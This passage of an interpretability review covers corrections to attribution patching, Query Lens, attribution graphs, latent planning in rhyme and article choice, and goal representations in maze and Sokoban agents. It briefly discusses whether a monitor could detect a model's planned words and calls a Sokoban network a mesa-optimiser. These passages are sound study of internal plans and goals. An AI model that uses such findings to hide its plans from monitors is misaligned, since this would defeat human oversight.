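For the answer direction p, the gradient is 1 everywhere, so the estimate is exact. Local gradients are least reliable for gates, and operands that pass through the same threshold have the same problem. On a run with the gate off, a researcher who ranked directions by attribution patching would find p and miss both g and F.

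The last row of the table uses *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a path from a to a′. In practice, researchers sample a few points on the path. With five evenly spaced points (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the estimate for the gate is 0.6 instead of the exact 0.5.

The result also depends on the path. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a common version that blends the input vectors of two prompts, which changes the operand and the task together. Suppose F and g both rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate. The later layer becomes active only in the last quarter of the path, so F and g each get a credit of 0.25. These credits add up to the true combined effect of 0.5, split equally between the operand and the operation. But starting from France with the gate on, a patch that removes either one alone lowers the logit by 0.5, twice the credit that each received.

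A related error occurs when a model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, as attention does with queries and keys. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with x = 3, a query of 4x and a key of 5x. The product is 180, so setting x to 0 lowers it by 180. Multiplying the gradient by the change in x gives a fall of 360, because this counts the effect of x twice, once through the query and once through the key. They correct this by halving the gradient.

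Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that on a real task the gradient stayed near zero over roughly the first and last fifths of a straight path. Their alternative path avoids such flat stretches, and the components selected with it reproduced the model's behaviour up to 17.7% better. Avoiding flat stretches may help more with ranking components than with measuring their effects. In the toy network, the flat stretch is part of how the network actually behaves, and sampling only outside it would give an estimate of 1.

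### Correcting the estimate

Kramár and colleagues made two early corrections to attribution patching, the first of which deals with attention. Suppose an attention head has two positions to attend to, and its score for the first is higher by 10. The first gets more than 99.99% of the attention, and the gradient is almost zero. If a patch reverses the difference, nearly all the attention moves to the second, but the gradient predicts a shift of less than 0.1 percentage points. Without this correction, attribution patching could easily miss a process direction that works through queries, like the "find the fruit" condition in Llama's filter heads.

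The fix recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In a test on Pythia 12B, it accounted for most of the improvement in finding important attention components that the original method had ranked too low.

The second correction deals with cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is 5.35 and the indirect effect is −4.35, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 20% reduces the estimated total to 0.13. To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then average the absolute values of the results.

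Later methods replace the gradient itself. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses coefficients that follow a separate rule for each type of layer. On the task of choosing between two names, its estimates for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large correlated with activation patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. However, the rules hold attention weights fixed, so the method leaves out any effect on where heads attend. The rule for activation functions wouldn't help with the toy gate either. It treats the function's on-off part as a constant, 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the predictions would still be 0 and 1.

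Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the error comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds, and much less from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They add a term for how quickly the gradient itself changes. If δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m, the corrected estimate is

estimate = δ · (gradient of m at a) + ½ δᵀHδ

They also split large patches into several steps and correct each step. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

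| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps with recalling facts, the task most like naming a capital. In Pythia, a single step doubled the error.

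Zhang and Wang also use the size of the extra term, relative to the original estimate, to flag unreliable estimates. The method assumes that m changes smoothly, which is true of the activation functions in most current language models but not of the toy gate. The toy network's second derivative is 0 at both g = 0 and g = 1, so the extra term is also 0. At g = 1, the reliability check would pass an estimate that is twice the true effect. Splitting the patch into steps helps because it samples the gradient on both sides of the threshold.

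Researchers often use attribution patching to choose a shortlist of components, then patch those components. A gate with an estimated effect of 0 would never reach the shortlist, so they would not test it. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of low-ranked components to check for missed effects.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a sample of components, including some with small estimated effects, and use the errors they find to adjust the remaining estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time patching the components with the largest estimates. Each component's errors also tended to recur across prompts for the same task. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75–79%.

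### Reading indirect effects as words

The logit lens uses only the direct path from a direction to the vocabulary. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add the paths through later attention and MLP layers. For an SAE feature with decoder vector v, the scores are

scores = U · (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) · v

where U is the unembedding and each J is the derivative of one later module's output with respect to its input. The identity matrix I lets v continue unchanged, and J adds the module's response. If we multiply out the brackets, the term containing only identity matrices is the logit lens, and every other term is an indirect path. The J-lens uses similar derivatives but averages them over later token positions as well.

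For one feature at the first layer of GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave unrelated tokens such as "soDeliveryDate" and "SCP", while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". The feature is probably a content direction, because the Query Lens tokens share a topic, even though its logit-lens tokens look as random as those of Nadaf's function vectors.

To test the readings more widely, Lee and colleagues increased features on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most and counted how many were among the lens's top 25.

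| Model | Logit lens | Query Lens | Coherence, logit lens | Coherence, Query Lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 5.1 | 7.0 |

For the coherence scores, GPT-5-nano rated how well each list fits a single theme, out of 10. Query Lens did better on both measures, but it still missed about 85–90% of the tokens that steering promoted. As with Arad and colleagues' output scores, the test uses neutral openings, which contain nothing for a process direction to act on.

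A second version of Query Lens uses the encoder to list input tokens that should activate a feature. Its lists included the most activating token in 14–39% of sentences, compared with at most 8% for a logit lens on the encoder. Comparing the two versions could help find features that detect one thing and promote another.

The advantage over the logit lens depends on the layer. These figures are for a smaller SAE on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers:

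| Layer | Logit lens | Query Lens | Variation between contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 16.1% | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 15.6% | 0.20 |

The last column is the share of a feature's estimated effect that changes with the text, from 0 for a constant effect to 1 for one that averages to zero. A high value doesn't identify a process direction, even though the effects of process directions depend on the input. If each country and gate setting is equally common in the toy network, the value is 0.75 for both the gate g and the operand F, and 0 for the answer p. So this measure, like the split into direct and indirect effects, can separate an answer from a gate but not a gate from an operand.

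Query Lens uses local gradients, so it has the same weakness as attribution patching. If a gate is far below its threshold in all the sampled text, the lens finds no indirect effect. When Lee and colleagues instead raised each feature to a fixed value and recorded which scores increased, the results were only slightly worse, and on one larger model they were slightly better.

Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace, so a feature could have different roles for different layers. They fitted a low-rank map from GPT-2's features to each later layer's response. Maps to the same layer overlapped more than maps to different layers. However, they measured overlap between the maps' outputs, which describe what each layer writes. Comparing the maps' input sides would better test what each layer reads.

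### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* traces the steps between a prompt and an output. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, the nodes are mostly features of a transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP layers. The strength of the edge from feature s to a later feature t is

edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight of the edge from s to t is the sum over every path from the vector s writes to the vector t reads, either along the residual stream or through attention heads. The weights of all edges into t, plus a constant, add up exactly to t's input before the threshold.

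In the toy network with France in the input and the gate at 1, the feature for "Paris" would have edges of 1 from both France and the gate. These edges and the constant −1.5 add up to its input of 0.5. The graph shows that both France and the gate contribute, which a gradient taken with the gate off does not. But the edges are equal, so the graph doesn't show which is the operand and which is the operation. If the gate were off, the Paris feature would be inactive and wouldn't appear in the graph.

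The edges are exact only because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values on the prompt. The graph shows what information a head moves, but not why the head attended where it did. If a direction's only role is to change a query or key, it has no outgoing edges and can be missing from the graph.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features leading to the output "Sally", but not the process that matched the second "Aunt" to the first. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the answer "B" came from the token "B", but not how the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes the graphs essentially useless. A graph for the filter heads would have the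 same gap, with an edge from "peach" to the answer "Peach" but none from the condition "is this a fruit?"

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keep this simplification by freezing attention. In these graphs, a "direct" effect can also pass through a head's value and output matrices, so the term covers more than it does in direct logit attribution.

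The graphs also describe a substitute model, which is corrected to match the real model's activations on one prompt but may respond differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. An edge is therefore a hypothesis to test by steering or patching the real model.

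### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. If the state at the query position contains features uᵢ in amounts aᵢ, and the state at the key position contains features vⱼ in amounts bⱼ, then a head's score for that pair of positions, before it becomes a weight, is

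score = sum over i and j of aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ) + bias and error terms

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, so they can find the heads that matter and then look up which pairs of features directed their attention.

This filled in some of the steps missing from the frozen graphs, which had shown only an edge from "small" to "large". When Haiku gave the opposite of "petit" in French, features for "opposite" on the query side helped direct attention. Suppressing them made the model favour "petit" and its synonyms over "grand". This supports Lindsey and colleagues' earlier suggestion that their antonym features work partly through attention.

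In the multiple-choice example, the heads' attention depended on a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Suppressing that feature at option B and adding it at A or C changed the model's choice accordingly. The feature works much like Llama's match flags.

An operation may have no direction of its own. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended to "banana" if the colour matched, and another set attended to it if the colour didn't match. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The query carries the colour, which is an operand, and the comparison is in the heads' weights. A search for a "check whether these match" direction could therefore fail even though the model performs the check.

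The method explains individual attention scores better than it explains the final attention pattern, because positions compete for attention. A head might attend to one position because something lowered its score for another, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. To count each head's contribution, Kamath and colleagues also replaced transcoders with SAEs at every layer, which makes effects through MLPs nonlinear again. The edges for those effects are therefore local estimates and may apply only to the prompt studied.

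*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks for low-dimensional signals that cause an attention head to attend from one token to another, using a single run and no substitute model. Such a signal could be a condition in the query or a flag in the key, so identifying its role would still require changing the task and the items separately.

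## Plan-like states: a future word that shapes the words before it

Most of the tests so far have concerned the next word a model writes. But some words are right only because of a later word. To write "an" before "accountant", a model has to use some information about the noun before writing it. Researchers call this *latent planning* when the plan exists in the model's activations but not in its text.

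### Predicting a future word is not enough

Probes can often predict words that a model will write much later, but this is weak evidence of planning because those words may simply be easy to predict. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although the task needs no plan.

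In a less obvious case, they gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals Llama 3 8B would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6–0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced the state at that token, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The models may have used information at other tokens, or chosen the animal only when they came to write it.

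A probe can also compute the answer itself. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave a model descriptions of simple worlds with several paths and tried to decode where a path the model hadn't chosen would lead. In one version, a probe could succeed by elimination, because identifying the chosen candidate determined the other. Sion then built pairs of worlds with the same choice and candidates but different answers. A decoder that used only what the two worlds shared would give the same answer for both, so it couldn't beat 50%. Accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly better than guessing.

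Sion concludes that representing a possible future, working through it and using it to make a choice each need separate evidence.

### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
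2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make room for it.

Their counterexample is "The capital of Texas is Austin". When the model reads "Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition. But the only word between "Texas" and "Austin" is "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital. Unless the "Austin" representation helps cause "is", the model has only stored an answer early.

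Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a definition that is easier to automate. An SAE feature is planning for a future word if it passes two tests:

- **Future-token encoding:** the word is among the top tokens when they project the feature's decoder vector onto the vocabulary.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an earlier token changes the word the model is currently predicting and at least one word between that and the future word, and removes the future word from the output.

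The second test requires the intermediate words to change, but doesn't check that the original words suited the future word. A feature could therefore pass because suppressing it makes the model change topic. The definition also excludes too much. Taken literally, it rules out "an accountant", because no word comes between the article and the noun.

Nainani and colleagues applied these tests to Gemma 2 2B on programming problems. One problem required sorting a list by the second element of each item, which has index 1 in Python. While the model was predicting a comma, a feature was promoting the "1" that the model would write eight tokens later. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1". This looks like a plan, because the comma lets the model add the sorting rule.

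Another of their examples is less convincing. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers, they trace a plan for the "2" in the formula back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. If the prompt asks the model to "find the n-th tetrahedral number", then at "find" the model hasn't yet read what it must find, so the feature could affect the program but couldn't encode a plan for that formula.

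### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Each model had to complete them with an article and a noun. The expected noun took "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. All the models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but their success with "an" depended on model size.

| Model size | Correct on "an" prompts | Active features for the planned noun |
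| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never; they always chose "a" | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Sometimes, improving with size | Many when correct, noticeably fewer when wrong |
| 14B | More than 80% | Many, whether correct or wrong |

The smaller models could often work out the noun. Given the right article, they produced the expected noun more than 60% of the time. On a similar task with numbers, small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could calculate the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

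Attribution graphs for the 14B model showed features for "accountant" feeding into features that promote "an". To check this in all five models, Hanna and Ameisen selected features that were active at the last token of the prompt and related to the planned noun. They counted a feature as related if it promoted the noun or its first part, or if the noun appeared in at least five of its ten most activating texts.

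On "an" prompts that a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. On "an" prompts it had answered incorrectly, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying these features had much effect on "a" prompts, probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

The "accountant" features might have raised the score of "an" directly through the unembedding. To test this, the researchers repeated both changes while freezing the model's other features, which left only the direct effect. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Much of the original effect must therefore have passed through later features, such as those that promote "an".

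This suggests that "accountant" is an operand, and that later layers apply an operation like "choose the article for this noun". In the 4B and 8B models, boosting the noun often corrected the article, so the operation was already present, and the article had been wrong at least partly because the operand was too weak.

However, boosting alone can't show that the article depends on the noun, since a general push towards "an" would also help on these prompts. A more informative test is to swap the planned noun for another and check whether the earlier word changes to match. Hanna and Ameisen did this with ten Chinese sentences. Chinese nouns need particular measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the new noun's measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the best. With later features frozen,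 the effect was about half as large, so some of it didn't depend on changes in those features.

They also boosted planning features while the models continued ordinary stories. The planned noun often appeared, but rarely with "a" or "an" before it. So the noun's features alone don't trigger the choice of an article. The context probably has to call for an article too, just as the toy network needs both France and the gate.

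Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, ran a related test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's state at the end of questions whose answer was "whale", subtracted the average for "elephant", and added the difference to the model's state at one token of a new question. Across 20 such noun pairs, this steering changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models.

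The small Qwen3 models' failure to write "an" doesn't contradict this. Maar and colleagues showed the models one example with each article, used questions that small models could answer, and measured how steering changed the choice of article. But their vectors contain everything that differs between the two sets of questions, which could include something that directly makes "a" or "an" more likely. Asking for answers with an adjective, such as "a large elephant" and "a large whale", could test this. Both take "a", so if the vector still made "an" more likely, it would contain more than information about the noun.

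### Planning a rhyme

A rhyme can involve a longer plan, because the last word of a line can affect all the words before it. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit". This meets both conditions, since the last word changed and the words before it changed to suit it.

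In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives another example, using the J-lens. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word affected the word before it. But the researchers made the replacement at every token, so the result doesn't show where the model stored the plan.

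Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen3, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14B model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the line's final sound and boosted those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

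Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. To test whether the new words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the steered model complete each. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line, so they found no strong evidence of backward planning. The test may not be very sensitive, because steering pushed the model towards the new rhyme in both cases.

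The models seem to retrieve the rhyme late instead. Some features are usually active two to four tokens before a line break. Near the end of the second line, they make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and carry information about its sound forward. Boosting these features early in the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens sooner. Strongly suppressing them in those models reduced rhyming to below 20% on couplets the models had previously rhymed.

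These features act like a process direction because they don't specify a sound, and the rhyme they lead to depends on the first line. A few words did occasionally show signs of planning. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the 14B model wrote "in the night". But when the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of that model's outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording that led up to it.

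### Finding the place where a model stores the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Probes could decode the future rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. To test whether the models used this information, they patched in states from a poem with a different rhyme. For example, they inserted the state from a line ending in "fear" into a poem whose first line ended in "fright". A successful patch led to endings like "and hoped that someone would appear".

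The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they patched all layers at one token.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B had what Ma and Rui call a causally active planning site at the line break. When they patched one layer at a time, most of the effect moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads accounted for most of this transfer. Patching all five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time, but patching any one of them, or the top three together, had no effect.

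The experiment used only five pairs of poems. Its prompts already included the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and it measured only the final rhyme, so it can show forward planning at the line break but not whether the rhyme affected the words before it.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the words before a rhyme prepare for it. They steered a model towards a new rhyme, such as "-ight", then removed the first line, the steering and the last word of the second line. If the remaining words had prepared for the rhyme, the model should still tend to complete the line with a word that fits it. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" leads to "light". All 23 models completed unsteered lines with their original rhyme more often than chance, and they generally completed steered lines with the new rhyme at a similar rate.

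This is better evidence of backward planning, but a shared theme could contribute to the result. Lines that end in "-ight" may often be about night or light, and a second line on the same theme could end in one of those words even if the model chose its rhyme at the last moment. The steering vectors could also encode the theme, because they come from averages over whole first lines.

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it also affected the words before the rhyme. Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme when they blocked attention to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. The model therefore uses rhyme information at the line break, but can rhyme without that information.

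*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin selected transcoder features by projecting their decoder vectors onto the vocabulary and looking for rhyming words. Boosting one of these features at the line break made its word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but didn't change the rhyme six words later, so at that position the feature was an answer direction for the next word.

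Jacopin then ran a test that used no features, replacing the whole state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This makes it unlikely that the first experiment failed only because it used the wrong features.

### Models, prompts or tests

Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. Ma and Rui used the same prompts and the same patch on every model, and patching at the line break had an effect only in Gemma 3 27B. They got the same pattern when they steered the largest model in each family. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1 70B showed no effect at the line break, while Maar and colleagues found one in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B.

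The choice of prompt matters too. Jacopin's main experiments used poems that stopped just before the rhyme, so the models had no line left to plan. The additional tests, in which the models wrote the whole line, are closer to the experiment on Claude. But the prompt can't explain every difference. When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the couplet about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step.

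The results for Qwen3 depend partly on the test. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen3 models, while Maar and colleagues found some in every model they studied, including Qwen3. Hanna and Ameisen changed selected sound features and left the steering on while they checked the new line. Maar and colleagues changed the average state and checked the line without steering. Running both checks on the same steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of check.

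The studies also test different things. A model with no plan at the line break can still get the rhyme later by attending to the last word of the first line. If it does so early enough, the rhyme can affect several words of the second line. Patching the line break would then have no effect, even though the model met both conditions for planning.

### The planned word and the process that works back from it

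In all these cases, the planned word is content. Hanna and Ameisen report that features like "accountant" seem to represent the word in general, even when the model isn't planning to write it. So a monitor that detected the feature couldn't distinguish a plan to write "accountant" from a recent mention of an accountant in the input. The word becomes part of a plan only when a later process uses it to choose the words that come before it.

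That process may have no direction of its own, like the comparison Claude 3.5 Haiku makes when asked whether a banana is yellow. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the second. In four couplets, patching these heads reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain". The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but affected the output only at certain words, usually near its end. Later MLP layers turned the rhyme into particular words. The process is therefore at least partly in the weights of these heads and MLP layers.

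Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary can reveal the planned word, but not how that word shapes the words before it. The method also favours features that make the model output a word immediately, as Jacopin's results show. Jacopin acknowledges that it would miss a plan held in features that don't project onto a rhyming word.

A plan might not include a target word. A model could have an instruction like "end with something that rhymes with the first line" and work out the word only when it gets there. Nainani and colleagues classify a feature that points to no future word as "neither", whatever its effect on the text. The features that make Qwen3 look back for a rhyme would probably be in this class.

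We could look for a plan of this kind by adding a candidate direction at the line break of many couplets with different rhymes. If the direction makes the model prepare a rhyme, each second line should become more likely to lead to a word that rhymes with its own first line. We could measure this without guessing the planned word by using Maar and colleagues' check, which removes the first line and the steering.

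## Goal-like states: representing an objective and being driven by it

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model ended its line with "habit", which also rhymes. Its plan changed while its aim of rhyming stayed the same. To identify a system's aim, researchers need to find whatever stays the same when its plans change and also determines which new plan it adopts.

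### Four readings of a goal direction

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a chess-playing language model that seems to be about capturing a queen. It could be any of four things:

| What the direction might be | Example | What should happen if we change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The topic of a goal | The text discusses captures | The model's comments change, but its moves don't |
| Someone else's goal | The opponent is after the model's queen | The model expects different moves from the opponent, and its own moves change only in response |
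| A target | The model chooses moves that help to capture the queen | The model makes different moves in different positions, all leading towards the new target |
| A habit | The model tends to bring its own queen out early | There is no target to change; a stronger habit makes the same kind of move more common, whether or not it helps |

A target is content, like "France" in a question about capitals. A system driven by an objective needs both a target and a separate process that combines it with the current situation to choose an action.

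An agent in a corridor of nine squares gives a precise example of the difference between a target and a push. If the agent is on square x and the target is on square T, the agent moves right when T > x and left when T < x.

| Change | Agent on square 1 | Agent on square 5 | Agent on square 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (T = 3) | right | left | left |
| Set T to 7 | right | right | left |
| Keep T = 3 and add a strong push to the right | right | right | right |

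On square 5, the new target and the push have the same effect. They differ on square 9, where the agent has to move left to reach the new target. So changing a target that drives the agent's behavior should redirect many different actions towards the new target, without affecting actions that already led there.

A network with a fixed habit can also behave the same in training as one that uses a target. If the agent always started to the right of its target, a network that always moved left would do just as well as one that used T. The difference would appear only when the agent started to the left of the target.

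### A maze agent with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a real network with this ambiguity. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

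Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes split, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate. Straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so the network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the maze, and in these 11 the activations were high near the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these activations with those from another maze. At the point where the routes split, the most likely move changed in 40% of cases if the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% if the cheese was in the same place. We wouldn't expect the first figure to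 be 100%, because the same move can lead towards both cheese locations.

They then edited a single activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, to mark a square that had no cheese. The network often went towards that square, and marking different squares sent it to different places, as you would expect if the activation represented a target. But the edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

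The edited channels hold the cheese's location, not an instruction to go there, so the edit in effect makes the network represent the cheese in the wrong place. The tendency to approach cheese, which is closer to what we normally call a goal, may be in the weights of later layers.

A second experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made it less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if it could no longer detect the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector set how strongly the network pursued cheese, adding it should have strengthened the pursuit, unless the pursuit was already at its maximum.

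A vector for the top-right corner had the reverse pattern. Adding it drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, which depend on context and are represented redundantly. Changing one direction may therefore not change the behaviour, even if that direction encodes a target.

### Routes and targets in Sokoban

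In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game without a built-in planner. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the network had extra time to compute before moving, these routes became more accurate.

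To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Route changed | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
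| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Some random vectors did much better than others, but the probe vectors beat the random average at every layer. The agent took a worse route but still put every box on a target, so its objective stayed the same and these directions encode a plan.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used harder levels and also tried to decode which target the agent would fill next. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future (100 is perfect) with how often changing the probe's output changed the agent's action to match.

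| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next target, the most goal-like item, was the hardest to decode and had the least effect. The network may not choose a next target as a separate step, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually found a better one and followed it. We'd expect this if the intervention had left the objective intact, although the rest of the network's state may also have kept parts of the old plan.

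Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found that the probes had mixed channels that hold the plan with channels that only correlate with it. They could read the plan directly from individual channels, each of which represents movement in one direction. Changing the channels for box movement produced a different chosen move in 86.3% of cases. Changing the channels for the immediate next action worked 99.7% of the time, but these channels are close to the output and behave like answer directions, so this result is weaker evidence about the objective.

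The network builds its plan through the weights between the channels, which extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles add negative values that spread back along a route and cancel it, and the stronger of two competing routes suppresses the other. Because the network computes its routes partly from the target squares, they work like T in the corridor.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this makes the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also argue that the path channels work like a learned value function, which estimates how good each move is. The training reward included a penalty for every step, but the channels don't encode a route's length. The network picks short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer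 of two routes.

The claim about value is questionable. The activations select between routes, but they don't measure how much reward each route would bring, and a probe in the 2024 study found no representation of a plan's value. The preference for short routes is also a disposition that affects what the agent does but has no direction of its own in the activations.

### A language model in a grid world

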